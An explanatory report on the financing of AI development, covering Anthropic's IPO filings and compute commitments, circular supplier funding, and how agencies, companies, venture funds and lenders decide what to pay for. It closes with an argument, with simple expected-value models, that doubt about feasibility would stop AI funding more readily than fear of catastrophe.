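# Who funds AI development, and would the money stop if its dangers were recognised?

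## Who pays for AI development, and how much?

Artificial intelligence (AI) development is the work of building and improving computer systems that perform tasks normally requiring human thought, such as writing software, translating or analysing evidence. Private companies and their investors pay for most of it. The money comes from large technology firms' profits, customers, venture capital, loans, share sales, and chip makers and cloud companies that invest in the firms they supply. Governments and charitable donors contribute smaller sums.

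People in the field distinguish capabilities research, which is meant to make AI systems able to do more, from safety research, which is meant to keep them from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. Several developers say they are working towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Frontier developers are companies that train the most capable AI models of their time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, do little else, while Google trains frontier models alongside its older businesses.

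Computing makes AI development expensive. Training a frontier model and running it for customers take enormous numbers of specialised chips in large data centres. The industry calls this capacity "compute".

Some financial figures on AI companies are checked more thoroughly than others. Auditors examine a company's annual accounts. Interim figures in a prospectus, the document describing a company's business and risks before it first sells shares to the public, are normally not fully audited, though the company is legally liable if they are false. Fundraising targets often reach the press from anonymous sources.

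### Technology companies and their customers

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, shopping, software and cloud computing (renting out computers over the internet), and they put a good deal of it into data centres and chips. Meta alone forecast capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as these) of between $135 billion and $145 billion in 2026, as the newsletter AI Central (2026) reported. Some of the machines will serve Meta's advertising and social networks, so not all of that is spending on AI development. Such companies also seek money from outside. By June 2026 Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI construction, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026).

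Customers pay developers by subscription or by amount of use. At Anthropic, usage-based sales brought in 79 per cent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Much of this comes from businesses. The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026) reported from Anthropic's filing that 11,900 customers were each worth at least $100,000 a year to the company by the end of September. Headlines tend to give a larger number, the annualised run rate, which projects the current pace of sales over a full year. Anthropic put its run rate at $81 billion at the end of October, while its revenue from January to September was $33.2 billion.

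OpenAI's customers paid it $13.07 billion in 2025, while its costs were $34 billion. An auditor checked these numbers, but OpenAI never filed them publicly. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, explains that they became public through the journalist Ed Zitron and that the *Financial Times* verified them.

### Investors, lenders and donors

When customers pay less than the work costs, someone else has to cover the rest. Venture capital investors buy shares in young private companies, expecting many to fail and a few to earn enough to repay all their investments. AI developers now raise more than venture capital usually provides. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single private round in May 2026, at a valuation of $965 billion. AI Central, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that by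 the end of October OpenAI was hoping to raise about $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, down from an earlier target of $30 billion at $1.4 trillion.

Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, closed on 20 November 2026 with 1,127,000,000 shares sold at $83 each, a total of $93.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). About $2 billion of that went to existing shareholders, who sold 23.6 million of the shares, as Anthropic (2026) had announced two days earlier, leaving the company roughly $91.6 billion before fees. Business partners had agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares privately at the same price, bringing Anthropic's total to about $117.6 billion. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the AI developer xAI, had raised $75 billion in June, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO*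 (2026).

Loans are harder to see because the borrower is often a company other than the developer. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) reported that Anthropic owed only $6.2 billion at the end of September, all of it to Amazon. But in October Bank of America, Citi, Morgan Stanley and Blackstone arranged $63 billion for a new company that will buy chips and networking equipment from the chip maker Broadcom and lease them to Anthropic from 2027, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (2026). The new company is the borrower, and it will repay the loan with Anthropic's rent.

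Philanthropy once mattered more to frontier AI development than it does now. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit funded by donations, and donors still support safety research. Anthropic records charitable giving as an expense, and CNN Chile reported about $2 billion of non-cash charges for the company's donation programme in the third quarter. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80 per cent of their shares.

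### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's accounts show how these sources fit together at one company. Anthropic made them public on 26 October 2026 in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its IPO, and updated them to the end of September in an amendment of 2 November. The figures are the company's own. CNN Chile's report of the amendment gives the following figures for January to September, except for the last item before the total, which comes from subtraction.

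| January to September 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 33.242 |
| Operating expenses (including 18.808 for compute and infrastructure) | −34.502 |
| Operating loss | −1.260 |
| Revaluation of convertible notes and similar instruments | −94.324 |
| Other expenses, mainly from financing deals with partners | −10.397 |
| Remaining items | +1.942 |
| Net loss | −104.039 |

About 91 per cent of the $104 billion loss, reported on revenue of $33 billion, comes from revaluing convertible notes, which are loans that the lender may exchange for shares. Suppose a supplier lends $1 billion and receives the right to swap the loan for shares worth $1 billion at the time. If the shares triple in price, the company owes something worth $3 billion and records a $2 billion loss, although it has paid out no cash. The newsletter thezvi therefore advises readers to treat the notes as if their holders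 had already converted them. Conversion is a real cost to the other shareholders, who end up with a smaller stake in a more valuable company, but the loss from revaluation is not money spent on AI.

The operating loss is the better guide to how much money the work used, and it was small, at $1.3 billion. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, followed by a loss of $567 million in the third, when demand exceeded its contracted computing capacity and it bought $5 billion of extra capacity at short notice and higher prices.

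By the end of September Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion from investors since its founding in 2021, and still held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. Most of that was to pay for computing that Anthropic had ordered but not yet received.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of the year, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion went to training, research and internal use. Customers paid several times what it cost to serve them, so their money was also funding the next models.

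### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic's contracts for future computing are far larger than anything in its past accounts, and published totals range from $518 billion to $900.9 billion. The lowest comes from Reuters, which drew on a confidential draft in September. The prospectus of 26 October left the total blank. MarketWatch then estimated up to $807 billion by combining contracts with different terms, as IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) explained. On the same day, Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026) counted $542 billion at the low end.

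Anthropic disclosed compute commitments of $895.4 billion on 2 November and raised the figure to $900.9 billion on 10 November. This total is preferable because it is the company's own. Anthropic expects to incur $70.7 billion of it in the year to September 2027 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The rest extends to 2045.

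Anthropic may not have to pay all of the $895 billion in its own 2 November total. Some $213.8 billion of it depends on conditions such as financing or regulatory approval, or comes with a right to terminate, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The remaining $680 billion or so has no such conditions or termination rights. But the total omits Google chips that Anthropic expects to receive between 2028 and 2031. Infobae values them at $125 billion to $150 billion, while National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) puts the payments outside the total at $150 billion to $175 billion.

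Some suppliers' contracts are much more binding than others. The terms below for the three cloud companies come from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and from Infobae, which is also the source for SpaceX's terms.

| Supplier | Amount | Runs until | When Anthropic may leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | at least $121.3 billion | July 2033 | serious breach by Google |
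| Amazon | at least $110.0 billion | April 2036 | serious breach by Amazon |
| Microsoft | at least $44.9 billion | June 2033 | breach by Microsoft, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceX | up to $120.5 billion | 2029 | 90 days' notice, from March 2027 |

Anthropic must pay the three cloud companies' minimums whether or not it uses the machines. Its deal with SpaceX is more flexible. In May the deal was worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). By October Anthropic expected to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered everything, according to the prospectus, as quoted by Hindustan Times (2026).

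Whether Anthropic can cover this spending depends on future sales. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) estimates that annual revenue would have to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup it, and notes that growth had slowed in the third quarter.

### How money circles between developer and supplier

Several of the companies that Anthropic pays also pay it. Google, Amazon and Microsoft rent computers to Anthropic, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it, as Forlini describes. The buyers of the $26 billion of privately sold shares all sell chips, memory or computing. They were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica*.

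In a simplified case, a cloud company buys $10 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer spends it all renting that company's machines. The developer reports $10 billion of new investment and the cloud company reports $10 billion of new revenue, but nobody outside the two companies has paid anything. In effect, the cloud company has traded computing time for shares, and it has had to pay for the chips and electricity from its other profits or by borrowing.

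Broadcom's dealings with Anthropic come close to this. Under an agreement of March 2026, Anthropic may cover certain equipment lease payments by issuing Broadcom up to $42 billion in convertible notes. The notes carry 9 per cent interest, which accumulates instead of falling due in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). UA.News reported that if Anthropic misses revenue conditions in the agreement, the rate rises to 13 per cent and Broadcom may convert the notes into shares at 85 per cent of the market price. Broadcom has also guaranteed part of the $63 billion equipment lease. If Anthropic stops paying and the used equipment sells for less than 72.5 per cent of the outstanding amount, Broadcom must make up the difference, which could cost it about $43 billion. A bad year for Anthropic would therefore hurt Broadcom as its supplier, lender,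 guarantor and shareholder.

Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, a professor at Columbia Business School, told *Fortune* that such guarantees may protect individual lenders while concentrating risk in the wider financial system, according to UA.News. Suppliers also have protections. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, so part of the suppliers' money depends on Anthropic's continued growth.

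Only part of the AI boom is companies paying each other. Forlini lists $20 billion of potential financing from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, while Anthropic has promised those two at least $231 billion. Most of that $231 billion will have to come from customers and from investors that don't sell chips. OpenAI was in a similar position in 2025, when close to half of its $34 billion of costs went to Microsoft, its largest computing supplier and a large shareholder.

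Circular funding makes totals easy to overstate. By Sean's calculation, Anthropic's $110 billion commitment to Amazon makes up about 19 per cent of the $578 billion of signed orders that Amazon's cloud business reported at the end of September. Adding developers' commitments to cloud companies' order books, and then adding the capital expenditure that will fill those orders, counts the same dollars up to three times.

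### The United States and other regions

American companies dominate private funding. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted $109.1 billion of private investment in AI in the United States in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China and $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. These figures cover money put into private companies, not what firms such as Google or Alibaba spend on their own data centres, and they probably miss much of the Chinese state's support.

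States elsewhere have announced large programmes. The same Stanford report lists a Chinese semiconductor fund of $47.5 billion, a French commitment of €109 billion and a Saudi initiative, Project Transcendence, of $100 billion. Such announcements cover several years, and some are only partly public money. The French total consists largely of promises by private and foreign investors, including the United Arab Emirates. By comparison, Anthropic alone raised more than twice the size of the Chinese fund in its share sales of November 2026.

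The US government matters to frontier AI developers more as a customer and regulator than as a source of capital, and it sometimes clashes with them. WGCU reported that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" in 2026 after the company refused to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Investors still bought Anthropic's shares after the Pentagon applied the label.

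### The share each source pays

Nobody can divide the world's spending on AI neatly by source, because of the double counting and because large technology companies do not separate AI from their other construction spending. A rough division is possible for individual developers. Customers covered about 33 per cent of Anthropic's operating expenses in the first nine months of 2025 and about 96 per cent in the same months of 2026. They covered about 38 per cent of OpenAI's in 2025. Investors, lenders and suppliers covered the rest.

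Anthropic raised $117.6 billion in November, about 22 per cent of it from suppliers and the rest from buyers on the stock market. Rzeczpospolita, citing CNBC's sources, reported that Anthropic aimed to sell around a fifth of the public offering to individual investors.

The balance could shift again as the computing contracts fall due. Anthropic's customers would pay it about $68 billion over a year at the third quarter's pace, or $81 billion at October's. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion under the contracts by September 2027, on top of salaries and all other costs. Any shortfall would come first out of the nearly $250 billion, before fees, that Anthropic had in September or has raised since. Investors have already handed over that money and cannot simply ask for it back.

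## How do funders decide which AI work to pay for?

Funders have the most control over AI work before they hand over their money. They use different criteria, so two funders can agree about the technology but disagree about whether to pay for it. Government agencies ask outside experts or their own managers whether a project is worth trying. Executives consider what would happen to their company if a rival built the technology first. Venture capitalists look at how large a young company could become, and lenders want to know who will repay them.

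### Government agencies

The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which mainly supports research at universities, chooses among projects that researchers propose. A programme officer, an NSF employee who knows the field, sends each proposal to outside experts. They judge its intellectual merit and broader impacts, which roughly mean the quality of the research and what society could gain from it. The officer then recommends whether to fund the proposal, and senior officials approve awards.

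Besides reviewers' scores, NSF considers whether a risky project might transform its field and whether the agency's other grants already cover the same approach, so the best-scoring proposals don't automatically win. Programme officers have had more discretion since December 2025, when NSF faced a backlog caused by staff cuts and a 43-day government shutdown. NSF's *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025), a memo to staff, requires two reviews instead of three for most proposals, and lets an officer who cannot find a second outside reviewer use one from inside the agency. McKenzie (2026), in *FYI science policy briefs*, reported that some critics fear NSF will become worse at picking the best proposals.

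NSF can reduce its support for a line of research without deciding to end it. If reviewers lose interest or Congress provides less money, NSF rejects new proposals one at a time. The agency prefers to commit a grant's full sum at the start, which leaves it with fewer obligations if later budgets shrink. Budget cuts then mostly affect people applying for new grants.

At the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for high-risk research, a programme manager proposes a goal, wins approval from the agency's leadership and then selects teams to pursue it. DARPA's *Heilmeier Catechism* lists eight questions for judging such proposals, written by George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977. The manager must explain without jargon what the programme is trying to do, how people do it today, what is new about the approach and why it should work, and who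 would care if it did. The other four questions concern the risks, the cost, the time needed, and the mid-term and final "exams" that would show success.

Managers have some freedom in how they use the list. Steven Buchsbaum, a former DARPA programme manager, described it to The Learning Agency as a "useful conversation starter". But the exams matter because they define failure in advance. A DARPA team that finds its idea doesn't work has failed its exam, while a university researcher with an NSF grant who finds the same thing can still have done good science.

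DARPA managers often fund several rival ideas and learn which of them work, according to *The DARPA Model*, so a manager can drop a team that fails and keep the programme's goal. Programmes also run for fixed terms, as DARPA's *Structured for innovation* explains. When a term ends, the money stops unless somebody makes a new case for it. Doubts about whether a goal is achievable can therefore affect DARPA's funding quickly, as happened with AI research in the 1970s.

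### Foundations and the Dartmouth grant

A private foundation can decide with much less procedure. The best-known example in AI is the Rockefeller Foundation's grant for a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which many people regard as the field's founding event. The mathematician John McCarthy and three colleagues coined the term "artificial intelligence" in their application. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, McCarthy asked for $13,500 to bring researchers together for two months.

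McCarthy wrote that by the summer he expected to have a model of a thinking machine that was "fairly close to the stage of programming in a computer", as Hertog recounts in Dartmouth's alumni magazine. The foundation's officers were more cautious. Warren Weaver, who directed its work in the natural sciences and knew computing well, gave the idea only restrained support and left the decision to Robert Morison, the director of biological and medical research.

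Morison offered $7,500 for five weeks. In a letter of 30 November 1955, he told McCarthy that his colleagues found the new field promising in the long run but "difficult to grasp very clearly". He called the grant "a modest gamble" and said they hesitated to risk a substantial amount so early. Their doubts led the foundation to cut the grant by almost half, but it still funded the work because it could afford to lose $7,500.

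The workshop was the high point of the foundation's support for computer science. Military agencies and companies were spending more and more on computing, so the field needed the foundation's money less. McCarthy's full request would be less than $200,000 in today's money. Under the December 2025 memo, NSF can approve a workshop of that size without consulting an outside reviewer.

### Companies

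At a large technology company, technical leaders estimate how much computing they need, the finance chief works out how to pay for it, and the chief executive takes the plan to the board. Meta's recent spending shows that they may have little evidence when they decide. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, recalled in *Muse Wonder*, on the podcast Cheeky Pint (2026), that at the end of 2025 the company was about to spend "like $100 billion, $200 billion" before it had seen the new AI models it was paying for. He was speaking loosely, but the range fits Meta's forecast of its capital expenditure for 2026.

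Zuckerberg asked Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, whether he was sure the company's AI investment would work, and Wang could not promise that it would. Susan Li, the finance chief, warned more than once that failure would be enormously expensive, according to NDTV's *Mark Zuckerberg Took $200 Billion AI Bet Before Knowing It Would Work*. Meta went ahead without a firm answer to DARPA's third question, why the approach should succeed.

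Zuckerberg could take such a risk partly because nobody can outvote him. He owns 13.4 per cent of Meta but controls 60.6 per cent of the votes through a special class of shares, according to CNA's *Explainer-Why is Meta creating a new class of non-voting shares* (2026). If Meta wasted $100 billion, he would bear about $13 billion of the loss and the other shareholders would bear the rest.

On 21 October 2026 Meta announced a new class of shares without votes, which it can sell to pay for AI without weakening Zuckerberg's control. A special committee of independent directors, which negotiated the change, proposed that he lose his extra votes in certain circumstances, such as his death or departure from the company, but he refused. He also said he would not support any large share sale that reduced his control. Zuckerberg's holding companies, which have 56.1 per cent of the votes, approved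 the plan on 20 October, according to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026). Geo News' *Mark Zuckerberg's California wealth tax deal, explained* (2026) notes that ordinary shareholders did not vote because he could approve the plan alone.

Shareholders who disagree with Zuckerberg can still sell their shares. That matters more to Meta now that it spends more than its business brings in. Meta (2026) reported that its operations produced $32.8 billion in cash from July to September 2026, while it spent $34.9 billion on capital projects. The company had $82 billion in cash and securities, so it was in no immediate difficulty, but a lower share price would make it more expensive to raise money by issuing new shares.

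Companies also cut some projects to pay for others. Meta expects Reality Labs, its headset and smart glasses division, to lose about $15 billion in 2027, down from $18 billion or $19 billion in 2026, as it moves investment mainly to AI. An AI project could lose its budget in the same way if executives preferred something else.

### Why executives worry about spending too little

Executives often defend their AI budgets by saying that spending too little would be worse than spending too much. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors on 23 July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was "dramatically greater". According to Fierce Network (2024), he said that data centres would last a long time and that Google could find other uses for any it did not need for AI. Investors were not convinced, and Alphabet's shares fell 5 per cent the next day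 (Axios, 2024).

Zuckerberg made a similar argument in September 2025. He told an interviewer that AI might well be a bubble and that misspending "a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in being too slow (Sherwood News). He said that if superintelligence, meaning AI that is more capable than people, could arrive in three years and Meta had built as if it would take five, Meta would be badly placed for the most important technology in history (Fortune, 2025).

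Some invented numbers show how the argument works. Suppose a company can spend an extra $200 billion on data centres. If very capable AI arrives soon, the spending pays for itself, while a company that held back loses $900 billion of profit to its rivals. If it does not arrive soon, the company that spent the money has wasted all $200 billion. Let p be the probability that it arrives soon. Spending is the better choice when

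p × 900 > (1 − p) × 200,

which holds whenever p is above about 18 per cent. If the company can reuse half of what it built, as Pichai suggested it might, it wastes only $100 billion, and a probability above 10 per cent is enough.

The answer depends heavily on the $900 billion, which nobody can measure and which an ambitious executive has reason to exaggerate. It also depends on rivals, because a company would lose much less by waiting if its competitors waited too. Each company's spending therefore strengthens the others' case for spending. The argument suits rich companies best. Zuckerberg said that Meta was "not at risk of going out of business" if its bet failed, as Windows Central reported. A developer without another profitable business could not be as confident of surviving.

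More recently both men have been able to point to results. In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) said in July that Google's cloud revenue had grown 82 per cent, driven by demand for AI. Meta said in October that its AI investments were already increasing its advertising revenue, but that it expected its newer AI work to take longer to pay off. Neither man has claimed that the spending is safe. Pichai said in November 2025 that the boom had "elements of irrationality" and that no company would be immune if it ended badly (Milmo, *‘We could hit a wall’*, *Guardian*, January 2026).

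### Venture capital

Founders usually present their plans to the partners of a venture firm, who decide whether to invest money from the firm's fund. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten companies. If nine fail completely and the fund's shares in the tenth become worth 30 times what it paid, the fund has still tripled its $100 million to $300 million.

The table shows what would happen on average to funds of this kind if each company had a different chance of succeeding.

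| Chance that each company succeeds | Average number of successes in ten | Average final value of the $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | $600 million |
| 10% | 1 | $300 million |
| 5% | 0.5 | $150 million |
| 3% | 0.3 | $90 million |
| 1% | 0.1 | $30 million |

The fund breaks even on average when each company has one chance in 30 of succeeding. It needs better odds than that, because its investors could have put their money elsewhere. If ordinary shares would have doubled in the same time, each company needs two chances in 30, or about 7 per cent. So a partner can invest in a company they think will probably fail, but not in one they think has almost no chance.

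Luck can move a fund's return far from the average. If each of ten companies has a 10 per cent chance of success and their fortunes are unrelated, all ten will fail about 35 per cent of the time. Spreading the same money over 30 companies reduces this to about 4 per cent. But the fortunes of AI companies are related. If progress in the technology they all use stopped, many could fail together, and owning more of them would give the fund little protection.

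The venture firm Sound Ventures turned $435 million into a stake in Anthropic worth $7 billion, about 16 times as much, according to a *Fortune* headline that appeared alongside Chan and Ortutay (2026), *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*. A gain that large could cover the losses on many failed investments.

Returns like this become much harder as a company grows. Investors who bought into Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026 would make 30 times their money only if it became worth nearly $29 trillion. They need a much better chance of success than the early investors did, because they can expect a much smaller multiple. David Cahn, a partner at the venture firm Sequoia Capital, wrote in October 2025 that only AGI would justify the investments companies were proposing for the next decade, as Milmo reports.

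Young companies usually raise money in stages, so one that disappoints may run out of cash because nobody will buy its next batch of shares. Venture investors therefore rarely need to demand their money back to end a project.

### Lenders

A lender earns only the agreed interest however well the borrower does, so one great success cannot cover its losses on nine failures. Suppose it lends $100 million for a year at 8 per cent. If the borrower repays, the lender earns $8 million. If the borrower fails and there is nothing to sell, the lender loses the full $100 million, so the loan loses money on average when the chance of failure is above about 7 per cent. If the lender can seize a data centre and sell it for $60 million, it loses only $40 million and can accept a chance of failure up to about 17 per cent.

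Lenders look closely at contracts and collateral, the property they can seize if the borrower doesn't pay. For a data centre, they want to know who will rent it, for how long, whether the tenant can leave early, and how much the building and chips would sell for. According to Milmo, some investors buy securities whose payments come directly from the rent that technology companies pay to data-centre owners. These investors may care more about a long lease with a rich tenant than about whether anyone builds AGI.

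The same news can affect shareholders and lenders in opposite ways. A new chip that halved the cost of computing might delight a developer's shareholders, since the developer could do more with its money, but older chips held by a lender as collateral would lose much of their value. Broadcom's guarantee on Anthropic's equipment lease depends on the resale price because of this risk. A disappointing new model might send a developer's shares down sharply but hardly trouble a lender whose tenant had years left on its lease and plenty of cash.

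In The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO signals AI market maturity, but investment bubble poses risks*, Bret Taylor, the chairman of OpenAI, counted among the more vulnerable businesses in AI individual data centres funded by debt and companies that serve only other AI companies. An owner with a single building and few tenants may have no other income if a tenant stops paying. Lenders can respond to such risks by charging more interest, asking for a guarantee or refusing to renew a loan when it falls due.

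Their caution also affects how the largest companies raise money. Meta said that borrowing on the scale it needs could damage its credit rating, which is one reason it wants to sell shares, CNA reported. Dennis Dick, a market strategist, told CNA that investors had already driven down the share prices of Oracle and CoreWeave because they borrowed more to expand in AI.

### Where danger to the public enters the decision

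NSF asks reviewers about a project's effect on society, mainly to find out what good it would do. McKenzie reported that the National Science Board, which oversees the agency, has proposed renaming the "broader impacts" criterion "societal benefits". University ethics boards review experiments on people, mainly to protect the participants, so a project that trains an AI model without human subjects may never come before them.

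DARPA's fifth question is "What are the risks?". The agency introduces its list by asking how much risk is worth taking for a large reward, which suggests that the question is mostly about the chance of failure, though a manager could also use it to raise a danger to the public. ARPA-H, a newer US agency for health research, is more explicit and added a question about how people might misunderstand or misuse a programme and how to prevent that (ARPA-H, 2024). The list sets no limit on how much potential for misuse is acceptable. A manager can answer by adding safeguards, so the question seems more likely to change a programme than to stop it.

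Before committing money to a company, venture investors and lenders carry out checks known as due diligence, which usually cover its accounts, contracts, lawsuits and legal obligations. A danger to the public counts in these checks if it could lead to a ban, a court judgment or a loss of customers. But the law normally limits a shareholder's loss to the value of the shares. If a company did $1 billion of damage, the fund in the example above could lose its $10 million stake but would owe the victims nothing more. A lender is even less exposed, as long as the tenant keeps paying rent.

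Boards and committees at large companies are supposed to watch for serious risks. When Meta's special committee recommended the new shares, a change meant to help pay for the company's AI work, its published reasons were the need for capital, long-term value for shareholders and the wish to keep Zuckerberg in charge. Public danger was not among them, though directors may discuss it elsewhere.

Lawsuits can later make a company pay for harm to the public. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay up to $18.59 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of American states and territories, over social media and teenagers' mental health. The settlement concerned products Meta had built long before, and the maximum payment equals about 13 per cent of the company's planned capital expenditure for 2026. Meta recorded a $9.89 billion charge for the settlement in the third quarter,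 and in the same announcement it raised the lower end of its 2026 capital expenditure forecast from $130 billion to $135 billion.

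## Why would doubt about feasibility stop funding when fear would not?

Funders rarely have to consider danger to the public before they pay for AI. An old argument holds that considering it would make little difference, because people who came to fear AI would keep paying for it and would stop only if they came to believe the goal could not be achieved.

### Vinge and Bostrom

The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, predicted that people would create greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. He thought that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was "in deadly fear of it". He argued that each advance in automation brings such a large economic or military advantage that anyone who forbade it would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

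Vinge did say that it might not happen if the technology failed. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had both argued against the possibility of thinking machines. Some researchers also suspected that a single brain cell did far more computing than most of their colleagues believed, in which case the computers of 1992 might have been ten billion times too weak to match a brain. If any of them were right, Vinge expected computers to become very powerful and then stop improving, without ever "waking up".

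In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people would keep developing AI because every step towards superintelligence pays. In his account, customers want better computers, medicines and entertainment, and armies want smarter machines. He saw no natural stopping point where opponents could persuade everyone to halt.

Bostrom was less certain about what would happen once AI approached human ability. He thought strong political opposition was possible then, since people might see superintelligence as a threat to their survival. But he expected development to continue, probably even without any guarantee of safety, because curiosity, ideology and the desire for profit or power could prevent people from agreeing on a ban and enforcing it. He also wrote that AI laboratories would get computers as powerful as a brain sooner if funding agencies better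 appreciated what such machines could do.

Neither man wrote that doubt would stop funders while fear would not, and no early text seems to say so. The argument about funding is a reconstruction from their remarks, and it differs from Vinge's in one important way. Vinge was writing about whether superhuman machines are possible, while funders can only act on whether they think so. A possible technology can go unfunded for decades because nobody believes in it, and investors can lose fortunes on one that was never going to work.

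### Bill Joy's proposal

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, shared Vinge's fears but thought people could still stop. In an essay for Wired (2000), he proposed "relinquishment", or giving up research into the most dangerous uses of robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (building machines from individual molecules). He included intelligent machines because he thought they might replace the human species. As a precedent, he cited the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons. These had taken enormous effort to develop, but terrorists or hostile states could then have copied them easily.

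Joy knew that his proposal would be harder to carry out than that one. Governments had developed the weapons of the twentieth century in their own laboratories, but companies were developing the new technologies and expected to make a great deal of money from them. To check that nobody was cheating, inspectors would need access to commercial secrets. Joy thought this would be difficult but possible.

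The philosopher Max More replied in *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000) that relinquishment was unrealistic. Another reply, *Why the future needs Bill Joy*, questioned whether anyone could know what was coming. Engineers can predict what they will build with existing science, but understanding intelligence requires new science, and nobody can predict when that will come.

Joy's career supports the argument about doubt better than his proposal does. In 1989 he told a nanotechnology conference that researchers had to worry about the ethics of their work. Physicists then convinced him that nanotechnology might not work, or at least not soon, and he turned to software for the internet. In the summer of 1999 a physicist told him that molecular-scale electronics had become practical, and his fear returned, stronger than before.

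He was one engineer, and he was not deciding whether to fund nanotechnology. But his story shows that fear of a technology is closely connected to belief in it. People don't usually worry about a machine they think will never work, so a funder who is frightened of AI has probably also become more confident that it will succeed.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

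1. Funders pay for AI when they expect to gain more than it costs them.
2. Each improvement brings its own profits or military advantages, so funders don't have to wait for AGI to be rewarded.
3. Most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.
4. If one funder refuses to pay, a rival will probably build the same thing, so refusing prevents little of the harm.
5. Funders who believe that the goal is out of reach expect no gain from pursuing it, whatever their rivals do.

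If all five are true, a funder who fears AGI still has most of the original reasons to pay for it, while one who no longer believes it can be built has lost them. The frightened funder also needs others to stop, because there is little point in stopping alone. A funder who thinks AGI is impossible can stop without any such agreement, since a rival who continues would only be wasting money.

The second premise is in some tension with the last. If each improvement pays for itself, a funder can think AGI is impossible and still pay for a better programming assistant. Customers now cover almost all of Anthropic's operating expenses, and presumably most of them are paying for what its models can already do. Doubt would stop that money only if it extended to the next product as well as to AGI.

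### An investor's calculation

A simple model helps to test the argument. Suppose a project costs C and succeeds with probability p. Success is worth V to the investor, but with probability q it leads to a catastrophe that destroys the payoff. The investor's expected gain is then

p(1 − q)V − C.

Suppose an AI project costs $10 billion, has a 20 per cent chance of success and would return $100 billion if it succeeded. With no risk of catastrophe, the investor's expected profit is 0.2 × 100 − 10, or $10 billion. If one success in ten ends in catastrophe and returns nothing, the expected profit is 0.2 × 0.9 × 100 − 10, or $8 billion. Most people would find that risk horrifying, but it reduces the investor's expected profit by only a fifth.

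The gain reaches zero only when half of all successes end in catastrophe. Doubt can also bring it to zero, without any risk of catastrophe, by lowering the chance of success from 20 per cent to 10 per cent. Fear and doubt are equivalent in the formula because the investor loses the payoff either way, so any difference must come from what funders believe. An investor could easily conclude from a failed experiment that a project's chances are half what they seemed. It would probably take much more to persuade someone who already funds AI that half of all successes would end in catastrophe.

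How much risk an investor will accept depends on how likely the project is to succeed. In every row of the table, the cost is $10 billion and the payoff is $100 billion.

| Chance of success | Expected gain with no risk of catastrophe | Risk of catastrophe at which the gain reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | $1 billion | 9% |
| 20% | $10 billion | 50% |
| 50% | $40 billion | 80% |
| 90% | $80 billion | 89% |

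Even a modest fear of catastrophe would stop the barely profitable project in the first row. An investor who was nearly sure of success would keep funding the work until catastrophe also seemed nearly certain. Under this model, fear will have less influence on investors who care only about money as AI improves and its success looks more likely.

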